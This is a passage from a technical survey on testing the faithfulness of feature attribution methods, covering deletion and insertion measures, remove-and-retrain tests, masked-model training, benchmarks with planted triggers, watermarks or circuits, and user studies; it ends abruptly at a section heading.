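Changing the input can reveal that a method gets every sign wrong, which randomizing the weights can't do. The most common test of faithfulness is to delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. The assumption is that deleting important features lowers the output more than deleting unimportant ones. Several measures are based on this idea, and they can contradict one another.

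### Deletion and insertion curves

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicted. A probability is preferable to a logit here, because a logit also changes with evidence that the classes share. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions. For any set of features $S$, let $x^{\setminus S}$ be the input without those features and $x^{S}$ the input with only those features.

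A deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. Averaging each curve over its steps gives one number per test:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} s(x^{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} s(x^{S_k})$$

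A good ranking makes the output fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test, so the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and searches directly for attributions that maximize the difference.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

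Some explanations only name a set $R$ of important features. For these, DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures in 2020:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reverses both directions because it measures how much of the original answer is preserved rather than how much is lost.

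Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and checks whether the scores $a$ predict the drop in output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(a \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Sarpong and Commey also list completeness as a measure of faithfulness, but methods like Integrated Gradients pass that test by design.

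### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Suppose a model computes $s = 0.6\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 1. Two explanations each name one feature:

| Feature named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

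Keeping only $x_1$ preserves more of the score than keeping only $x_3$, so naming $x_1$ scores higher on sufficiency. Naming $x_3$ scores higher on comprehensiveness, because $x_2$ makes up for the loss of $x_1$ but nothing makes up for the loss of $x_3$.

The insertion and deletion curves conflict in the same way. The ranking $x_1, x_3, x_2$ does better than $x_3, x_1, x_2$ on insertion (0.65 versus 0.60, higher is better) but worse on deletion (0.65 versus 0.55, lower is better).

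Infidelity can even rank the same two methods in opposite orders, depending on how $I$ is distributed. Occlusion gives the three features scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If $I$ deletes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06. If $I$ is equally likely to delete any non-empty set of features, occlusion has an infidelity of 0.10 and the Shapley values have 0.05.

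Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different one of three explanations, even for a model whose score never falls when a feature is added. They trace such conflicts to three choices, and the table shows these choices for six common measures.

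| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favor | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | scores predict the change in output | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features deleted, all of one size | summed scores track the drop | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features deleted | large drop | single result |
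| Area over the perturbation curve | top features deleted, at several sizes | large drops | average |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | small drop | single result |
| Insertion | top features restored, at several sizes | high output | average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open. An explanation that names $x_1$ could mean that $x_1$ is enough for most of the score, which is true, or that the model needs $x_1$, which is false. The argument is persuasive because every number in the example is exact, so better measurement couldn't settle the conflict. The user has to decide what the explanation should claim based on its purpose, such as telling an applicant why a bank refused a loan. How to treat the replacement for a deleted feature is less clear. Shanklin and colleagues allow that it could be part of the claim in some settings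 and a source of measurement error in others.

The conflict also appears with real networks. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compared methods on image segmentation networks. A method that alters whole regions did best in the deletion test on both datasets, while a gradient method did best in the insertion test, where broader maps tended to score higher.

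Many wins on one kind of test are therefore weaker evidence for a method than they seem. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, with an average improvement of 11%. But both measures used in those comparisons delete sentences from the prompt, so the results don't show how the method would do on sufficiency.

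### When the altered input is the problem

With all these measures, the output may drop partly because the altered input is unlike the training data, rather than because evidence was lost. Suppose that deleting 20 random words from a review lowers a model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, and deleting the 20 highest-scored words lowers it to 0.55. The ranking accounts for only 0.05 of the second drop of 0.40.

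Comparing with random deletion helps only partly, because one large hole and many scattered ones can make an image strange in different ways. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* alters the images in two ways because the results can depend on which one is used.

Optimizing a feature ranking for the deletion test makes the problem worse. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang, who searched for the deletion order that changes the prediction most. Such an order gets an excellent score, but it may reflect how the network reacts to deletions more than how it processed the original input.

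### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network so that the altered inputs are no longer strange to it. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Score the features of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scored features in each image with an uninformative value.
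3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features carried information that the new network couldn't learn from the remaining ones. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of features removed. They also checked the test on artificial data, using a ranking that put the informative inputs last. Accuracy stayed level until the removal reached those inputs, after 75% of all inputs were gone.

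On photographs, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. That finding was influential, but several objections make it weak evidence against the methods.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the scores explain. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a correct map highlights the water. After ROAR removes the water, the new network can learn to recognize the boats themselves. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution method gets a bad result for a correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

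Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that the procedure requires a lot of computation and leaks the correct label. It leaks the label because the scores for a training example explain its correct class, so the positions of the removed inputs can reveal that class. In an extreme case, the method might always remove the top left corner from images of cats and the bottom right from images of dogs, and the new network could then classify the images by the missing corner.

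ROAR results can also improve through changes unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps without using the network or the data. By the data processing inequality, this can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR results. They trace this to ROAR giving better results to blurry maps, a bias they found on three image datasets and also in a variant of the test called ROAD. A likely reason is that a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbors, but with a blurry map the test removes whole patches, including those neighbors.

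### Retraining tests re-examined

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) reproduced the surprising result and offered an explanation. They removed 90% of the pixels from images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both small photographs). Under ROAR, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random on every dataset.

They blame much of this on negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so the remaining pixels are often those that count strongly against the class. These pixels can be very informative. In one image of a 7, the pixels with negative scores formed a 1.

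The removal can even make such pixels more informative. Suppose a feature appears in 40% of the images of class A and 80% of the images of class B, and the classes are equally common. An image with the feature then belongs to A with probability 1/3. If the feature has high scores for B and negative scores for A, ROAR deletes it from B's images and leaves it in A's. Every image that still has the feature then belongs to A, and the new network can use this clue even though the test created it.

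Methods that explain probabilities can give a feature a negative score even if it raises the logit of the class. This happens when the feature raises other classes' logits by more, which lowers the probability of the class.

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scored features and removing the rest. If the attribution method is good, the new network should then have high accuracy. The table shows the accuracy with 10% of the pixels left, from the extended version of the study, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025).

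| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, top 90% removed | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, top 10% kept | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10, top 90% removed | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
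| STL-10, top 10% kept | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

When the top pixels are kept, all three methods beat random and Integrated Gradients ranks first every time. Hooker and colleagues had tried a version of this test and found that it hardly distinguished between methods. The extended version argues in reply that their comparison included both methods that give negative scores and methods that report only the size of a score.

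The two kinds of test are most useful together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.5% with the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest and 84.2% with the 10% it scored lowest. Both ends of its ranking therefore contained informative pixels, and the signs of its scores did not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. This is not a defect in a measure of sensitivity, because a negative slope means only that brightening the pixel would lower the class score. Of the three methods, only Integrated Gradients gave higher accuracy with its highest-scored pixels than with its lowest-scored ones on all three datasets.

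However, the new test may favor Integrated Gradients, because Cai and colleagues removed pixels by setting them to the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 to any pixel that already equals the baseline, and removing such a pixel changes nothing. It therefore rarely includes these pixels in the 10% it selects, whatever the network has learned, while the gradient can. Cai and colleagues also take the ranking as evidence that the test works, because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. That reasoning is circular if the test is supposed to judge the methods. The label leak also remains, and it now makes methods look better instead of worse.

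### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

To reduce computation and stay closer to the original network, Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only its last layer, using 10% of the training images. They estimate that this is 100 times as fast as full retraining. It also weakens the objection that the test measures a different model, because the layers that extract features from the image stay the same.

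They used this version on two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T. For each method, they measured accuracy after keeping the highest-scored pixels and after removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, roughly the average gap in percentage points, where higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
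|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but was hardly better than random on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that the path from the baseline may run through a long flat region, which would explain why gradient times input did just as badly. They also suggest that effects may cancel along the path. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both partial derivatives are 0 along the whole path, so both features score 0, although deleting either one would raise the output to 1.

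They think noise helps by sending the path through places where the effects don't cancel. In their own example, noise wouldn't help, because the slopes, $2(x_1 - x_2)$ and $-2(x_1 - x_2)$, still average 0 when the noise averages 0. It is therefore unclear why the noisy version succeeds.

### Changed tests for language models

Language models complicate these tests because they can often answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* found that this limits comprehensiveness for every method it tested.

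*ICE* (2026) compares each explanation with random ones, using two ways of altering the text, one of which is deleting words. It tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models and four English datasets, for 56 combinations. With deletion, the explanation beat random ones less than half the time in 18 combinations. Most of these involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Compared with the other alteration, deletion made explanations look more faithful on short film reviews but, for most of the models, less faithful on long ones.

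Another approach deletes words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In a test by Zhao and Shan, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. Let $H_{\text{keep}}$ be the resulting change in the model's probabilities for the next token, $H_{\text{remove}}$ the change when high-scored words are likely to go instead, and $H_0$ the change when every word is missing. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are then

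$$\frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods do better on this test by giving high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and reached only 0.089. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36.

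With this correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both language models in the study. But on soft comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first on both, but on one model it led the runner-up by only 0.520 to 0.517. Most methods beat random scores only when the text kept more than about half its words. The test replaces removed words with vectors of zeros, so its inputs are still unnatural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

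### Models trained to be masked

A more thorough remedy is to train the model itself on inputs with missing parts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Its original training hides only about 15% of the words, but a deletion test can hide all of them, so they fine-tuned it with half of each batch intact and the other half masked at random rates from 0% to 100%. Unlike ROAR, this produces a single model that can be both used and tested.

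They then masked the highest-scored 10% of tokens, recalculated the scores for the rest, masked the next 10%, and continued until nothing remained. Recalculating the scores accounts for redundancy. In the example with three features, $x_2$ has an occlusion score of 0 while $x_1$ is present, but 0.6 once $x_1$ is gone. They call an explanation faithful if masking tokens in this order reduces accuracy more than masking them at random. At each step, they also tested statistically whether the model's internal activations resembled those for ordinary masked text. This test can detect unusual inputs but can't rule them out.

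Across 16 datasets, methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This is partly expected, since the test also masks tokens. But it shows that occlusion can work well when the model is able to handle missing tokens.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea from fine-tuning to the whole of training. Their 8-billion-weight model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the words. They call an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a specified set of changes, and if those changes are of a kind used in training. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so training a model for masking need not severely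 harm its performance.

Training on masks satisfies the second condition for deleting words but doesn't guarantee the first. The paper defines a token's importance as the drop in the logit when the mask replaces the token, but calculates the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. These are different quantities. In the two-feature network introduced at the start, replacing either feature alone has no effect, while Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 0.5.

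The paper also describes the path from the mask to the word as a series of states that the model was trained on, but the model was trained only on the two ends. In training, each position holds either a whole word or a whole mask, never a blend. Masking words one at a time and rerunning the model would avoid both problems, but it would require one run per word.

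## Tests with a known right answer

Deletion and retraining tests are meant to show what a network relies on. A tester can instead plant the cause of a prediction in the images, in the training labels or directly in the network's weights, and check whether an attribution method finds it. The tester then knows the right answer in advance, but only if the network uses the planted cause.

### What guarantees that the network uses the planted cause

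The right answer can be either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the network's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the two and uses the second to judge methods. By that standard, a method should reveal a misleading shortcut if the network has learned one.

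Synthetic data alone show what determines the label, but not what a trained network uses to predict it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) draws circles, squares and triangles over crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape's pixels as the right answer. The background doesn't predict the class, so an accurate classifier must use the shape, but it may not need all of those pixels, since a single corner rules out a circle. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out more generally that even a perfectly accurate network may not have learned the rule behind the labels.

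*AttributionLab* designs the network as well as the data, and *XAI-Units* (2025) also argues for handcrafted networks. Designing the network gives the firmest guarantee that the right answer is known, but designed networks may differ from trained ones in ways that favor some methods. A method that fails on a designed network does not work on every network, but success there is only weak evidence that it works on trained ones.

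Other tests modify real data so that the right answer is known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) did this and found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (passages that a model selects as the basis for its answer). Such a test is most convincing when the feature planted in the data is the only one that predicts the label, because any accuracy above chance on new examples must then come from that feature.

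Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects onto scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter more to the first network than to the second, so researchers can test attribution methods without knowing exactly how much it matters to either. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features.

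The image grids used to test competition between classes also have a known answer, since the scores for a class should fall on its own photograph. But in an ordinary network, a neighboring photograph may count as evidence against the class, so scores there aren't always errors. A stricter version of the test cuts the connections from the other photographs so that they can't affect the output.

### Measuring the effect of each part

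FunnyBirds is a set of synthetic pictures of birds made up of a beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. The tester removes a part, and the resulting fall in the trained network's output is the right answer for that part's importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so these pictures aren't off-distribution. But this right answer is an occlusion effect, so if the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the class, removing just one of them doesn't lower the output, and the "correct" score for both is 0.

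Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to bird silhouettes, time series and tables. The table below shows how closely five of their nine methods matched the right answers. A value of 1 means that the scores have the same distribution over the features as the right answers.

| Method | Silhouettes | Table with three columns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.64 |
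| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.56 |

No method did well on silhouettes, and the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. LIME came last on one measure but reached 0.93 on another, a measure of whether important pixels outrank random ones. The gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. LIME assigned scores to whole patches, which separated the bird from the background but not the bird's important parts from its other parts.

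The gradient's high score in the table is almost guaranteed by how the right answer was defined. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each feature by one hundredth of its range and took the change in output as the right answer, which is nearly the slope that the gradient measures. By this standard, the exact contributions in the investment example would be wrong.

### Planting a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. For their benchmark, Yang and colleagues added a trigger to some training images, relabeled those images as a target class and retrained the network. The trigger was either a translucent watermark or an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. Adding the trigger to an image switched the prediction to the target class in up to 100% of cases. Since nothing else in the image changed, the trigger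 must have caused the switch, although the network may not use every pixel of it.

To test a method, they computed scores for the target class and replaced the highest-scored pixels with the same pixels from the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, the network should return to the original class. Unlike deletion, this moves the image toward a real photograph instead of leaving holes in it. They used three measures:

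- how often the network still predicted the target class;
- what share of the trigger's pixels the method had found;
- how far the outputs for the target class and the original class returned to their clean values.

The last measure exposes methods that merely disrupt the target class without restoring the original one.

The study compared nine methods on small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet. With the watermark, gradient and path methods generally beat Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad, whose coarse maps can't isolate single pixels. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and path methods did best on traffic signs, but path methods were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger. Every method was better at lowering the target class than at restoring the original one. Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier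 to find.

The rankings depend partly on the setup. Gradient methods did better with absolute scores than with signed ones, so Yang and colleagues used absolute values for them and signed scores for the other methods in the final comparison. They also used the benchmark's results to choose between logits and probabilities for each family of methods. They left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they considered unreliable and slow, so the benchmark can't show whether removal methods would have done better. A trigger is also an unusually simple cause, whereas the evidence in a natural photograph is often spread over many redundant features.

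### A watermark that every network highlights

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a network that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. This became a prominent example of attribution exposing a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such maps would highlight a watermark even if the network had not learned a shortcut.

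One study used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of a dataset. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture. In the second, half the images of each class had the watermark, and in the third, none did. For each version, 25 networks were trained, using five random data splits and five random starting points. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dog image ranks above a randomly chosen cat image.

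| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks linked to the class | Tested with watermarks on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became uninformative. A useful attribution method should distinguish them from the other networks.

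Clark and colleagues then computed scores for every test image with and without the watermark. They took the absolute values of the scores and divided the average in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was close to 1 without the watermark and rose to around 2 with it for all three kinds of network. The next table shows how much of the variance in the ratio each factor explained. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a randomized relative of Integrated Gradients.

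| Method | Whether the test image had a watermark | Whether training linked it to the class or balanced it | Which of the three datasets the network was trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 3% | 15% |

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been linked to the class, so the scores reflected some of what the networks had learned. But the difference was far too small for a user to tell from a map that a network had learned a shortcut. The highest ratios came from the networks trained without watermarks, which couldn't have learned any link between watermarks and dogs. An edge detector also highlighted the watermark. Moving the watermark to a random place in each image gave equivalent results.

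Next, they reversed the brightness code, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The images looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area lower scores than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. These methods scale their scores by a pixel's distance from zero. A bright watermark increases that distance in the usual code and reduces it in the reversed one. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark higher scores, which suggests they respond more to its edges.

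A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, the score for brightness depended mainly on the test image's brightness, regardless of the network's training data.

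Taking absolute values is an important limitation, because signed totals might separate the networks better. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark's scores for "dog" should be mostly positive, while in the other networks positive and negative scores may largely cancel. For Integrated Gradients, using the unmarked photograph as the baseline could also help. The scores would then add up to the watermark's effect on the output, but only someone who already suspected the watermark would choose this baseline.

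Clark and colleagues kept the default settings, including the LRP settings from the 2019 study, because users can't tune a method toward an answer they don't know. They tested only small networks with three convolutional layers, so larger networks may behave differently. The networks trained on balanced watermarks may also have used the watermark to correct the pixels beneath it. If so, high scores would correctly reflect the computation.

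The map is weak evidence for the 2019 conclusion about the horse images, because a network that had learned no shortcut could have produced a similar map. The conclusion may still be right, and removing the watermark and checking whether the prediction changes would test it more directly.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

A network that uses a watermark only to correct the pixels beneath it treats it as a suppressor, like age in the earlier example about blood pressure. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a variant of the two-input example from the first section:

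$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $y$ is the label and $d$ is independent noise, so the best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$. A suppressor can have the larger weight. If $x_1 = y + 10d$, the best predictor is $x_1 - 10x_2$.

Suppose that $y$ and $d$ are independent coin flips with values of 1 or −1. Someone who sees only $x_2$ can guess $y$ correctly half the time. Seeing only $x_1$ raises this to 75%, and seeing both raises it to 100%. When $y$ is 1 and $d$ is −1, the inputs are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, and the methods score them as follows:

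| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the methods assign all the importance to the suppressor, $x_2$. Even the conditional Shapley value assigns it half, because $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

Haufe and colleagues regard all these scores for $x_2$ as errors, because $x_2$ is not associated with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) likewise defines a feature as important only if it is associated with the label. Several benchmarks apply this standard. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly by it. *EXACT* (2024) hides T and L shapes in smoothed noise. The smoothing makes noise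 outside a shape correlate with noise inside it, so the outside pixels become suppressors, and methods lose points for highlighting them.

The best argument for this position is that shortcuts and suppressors call for opposite responses. A network that relies on a shortcut may fail when conditions change. But in the watermark study, the networks trained on balanced watermarks did equally well with and without watermarks, so trying to correct them could only have made them worse. Similarly, a hiring model may use an applicant's sex only to remove its influence on another feature, so a high score for sex can't show whether the model is discriminating or correcting for that influence.

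Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the right choice depends on the application. They favor scores true to the model for explaining credit risk and scores true to the data for biological discovery. In the coin example, an engineer who dropped $x_2$ because it scored zero would reduce accuracy from 100% to 75%. Methods that give a suppressor a nonzero score automatically have an advantage in deletion tests, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

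Requiring each feature to be associated with the label also excludes some features that matter. If the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip alone is associated with the label, so neither could get a score, although together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues mention that scientists hope to use attribution to discover diseases caused by interactions between genes, but this requirement could exclude the genes involved.

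The two sides agree on what the model computes but disagree about what a score should measure. A benchmark that penalizes high scores for suppressors tests whether a method finds features associated with the label, so a poor result doesn't show that the method misdescribes the model. Users can get both kinds of information by combining a score that describes the model with a separate test of each feature's association with the label. The Pattern method for linear models similarly relates the model's output to one feature at a time. In the example, the output equals $y$, which is correlated with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$, so only $x_1$ gets a nonzero score.

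### Recovering a planted circuit

Testers can also plant mechanisms inside a network. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so testers know the circuit exactly. But most weights in a compiled network are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained one.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from compiled programs. During training, they patched a component, made the same change in the program, and penalized the transformer if the results differed. They also patched components outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the answers.

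They then tested circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect, recovered the circuits significantly better than attribution patching or learned masks. The Integrated Gradients version of attribution patching did not differ significantly from ACDC. The gradients in these models were very small, which would explain why plain attribution patching did badly. They may have been small because training continued until the models were perfect.

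Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large ones. This argument isn't convincing for attribution patching, because the small gradients may come from the unusual training, and the method did well on several real language models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The planted circuits also aren't completely certain, since setting components outside them to zero changed the output, although replacing those components with their averages did not.

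Like the small networks compared earlier, transformers with the same outputs can work differently inside. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiled two programs that detect the letter pair "ab", one using a single joint rule and the other combining separate checks for "a" and "b". Their outputs agreed at all 98 positions tested. Planting circuits is also hard to scale. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the *InterpBench* training to 30 more candidates, and only 8 passed its checks. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains a known algorithm into an existing language model, which could make the tests more realistic.

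### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Even if a search finds a good circuit, researchers still need a score to identify it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether faithfulness scores do this, using ten *InterpBench* models and four language-model tasks. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits in two ways. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's when all activations outside the circuit were replaced with others. The behavioral test measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for nearly all tasks meant the same answer as the full model. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the behavioral test.

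They first made alternatives without a search method, by swapping components in and out of known circuits. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of alternatives, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, it misranked about 70% of pairs on two of the planted models. The table shows the results for circuits found by search methods, using activations from other prompts. The average loss is the mean difference in behavioral accuracy between the two alternatives in a misranked pair, in percentage points.

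| Search method | Language models: pairs misranked | Language models: average loss | Planted circuits: pairs misranked | Planted circuits: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients version | 24.4% | 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Learned masks | 13.2% | 2.0 | 16.2% | 0.1 |

The errors were therefore common but usually small. With zeros as replacements, they could be much larger, and on one planted model the score ranked the planted circuit below alternatives that were on average 61 points worse.

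Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the components inside the circuit. They selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on two sets of prompts and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the same restorations worked on new prompts. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, the result shows that the surrounding activations can change which circuit scores higher, but not how often they cause errors.

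The study also does not directly measure recovery of the planted mechanism, because it judges a circuit by how many of the model's answers it reproduces rather than by how many of the planted components it contains. The two criteria can disagree. On one *InterpBench* task, the planted circuit matched 97.8% of the full model's answers, while circuits from the Integrated Gradients version of attribution patching matched 100%.

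## Whether attributions help the people who use them

A score can describe a model correctly without helping the person who reads it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. A convincing explanation can also lead someone to accept a wrong answer. Faithfulness tests can't detect either problem because they don't involve people.

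In most user studies, participants do one of three things: predict the model's output for new inputs, look for a flaw that the researchers planted, or make their own decisions with the model's help. The choice of comparison group matters because people may do well without any explanation, or look more carefully at an image just because something is drawn on it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments that control for both. One group saw no explanations during training, and another saw maps of visually striking regions, which contain no information about the model.

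### Predicting the model's output

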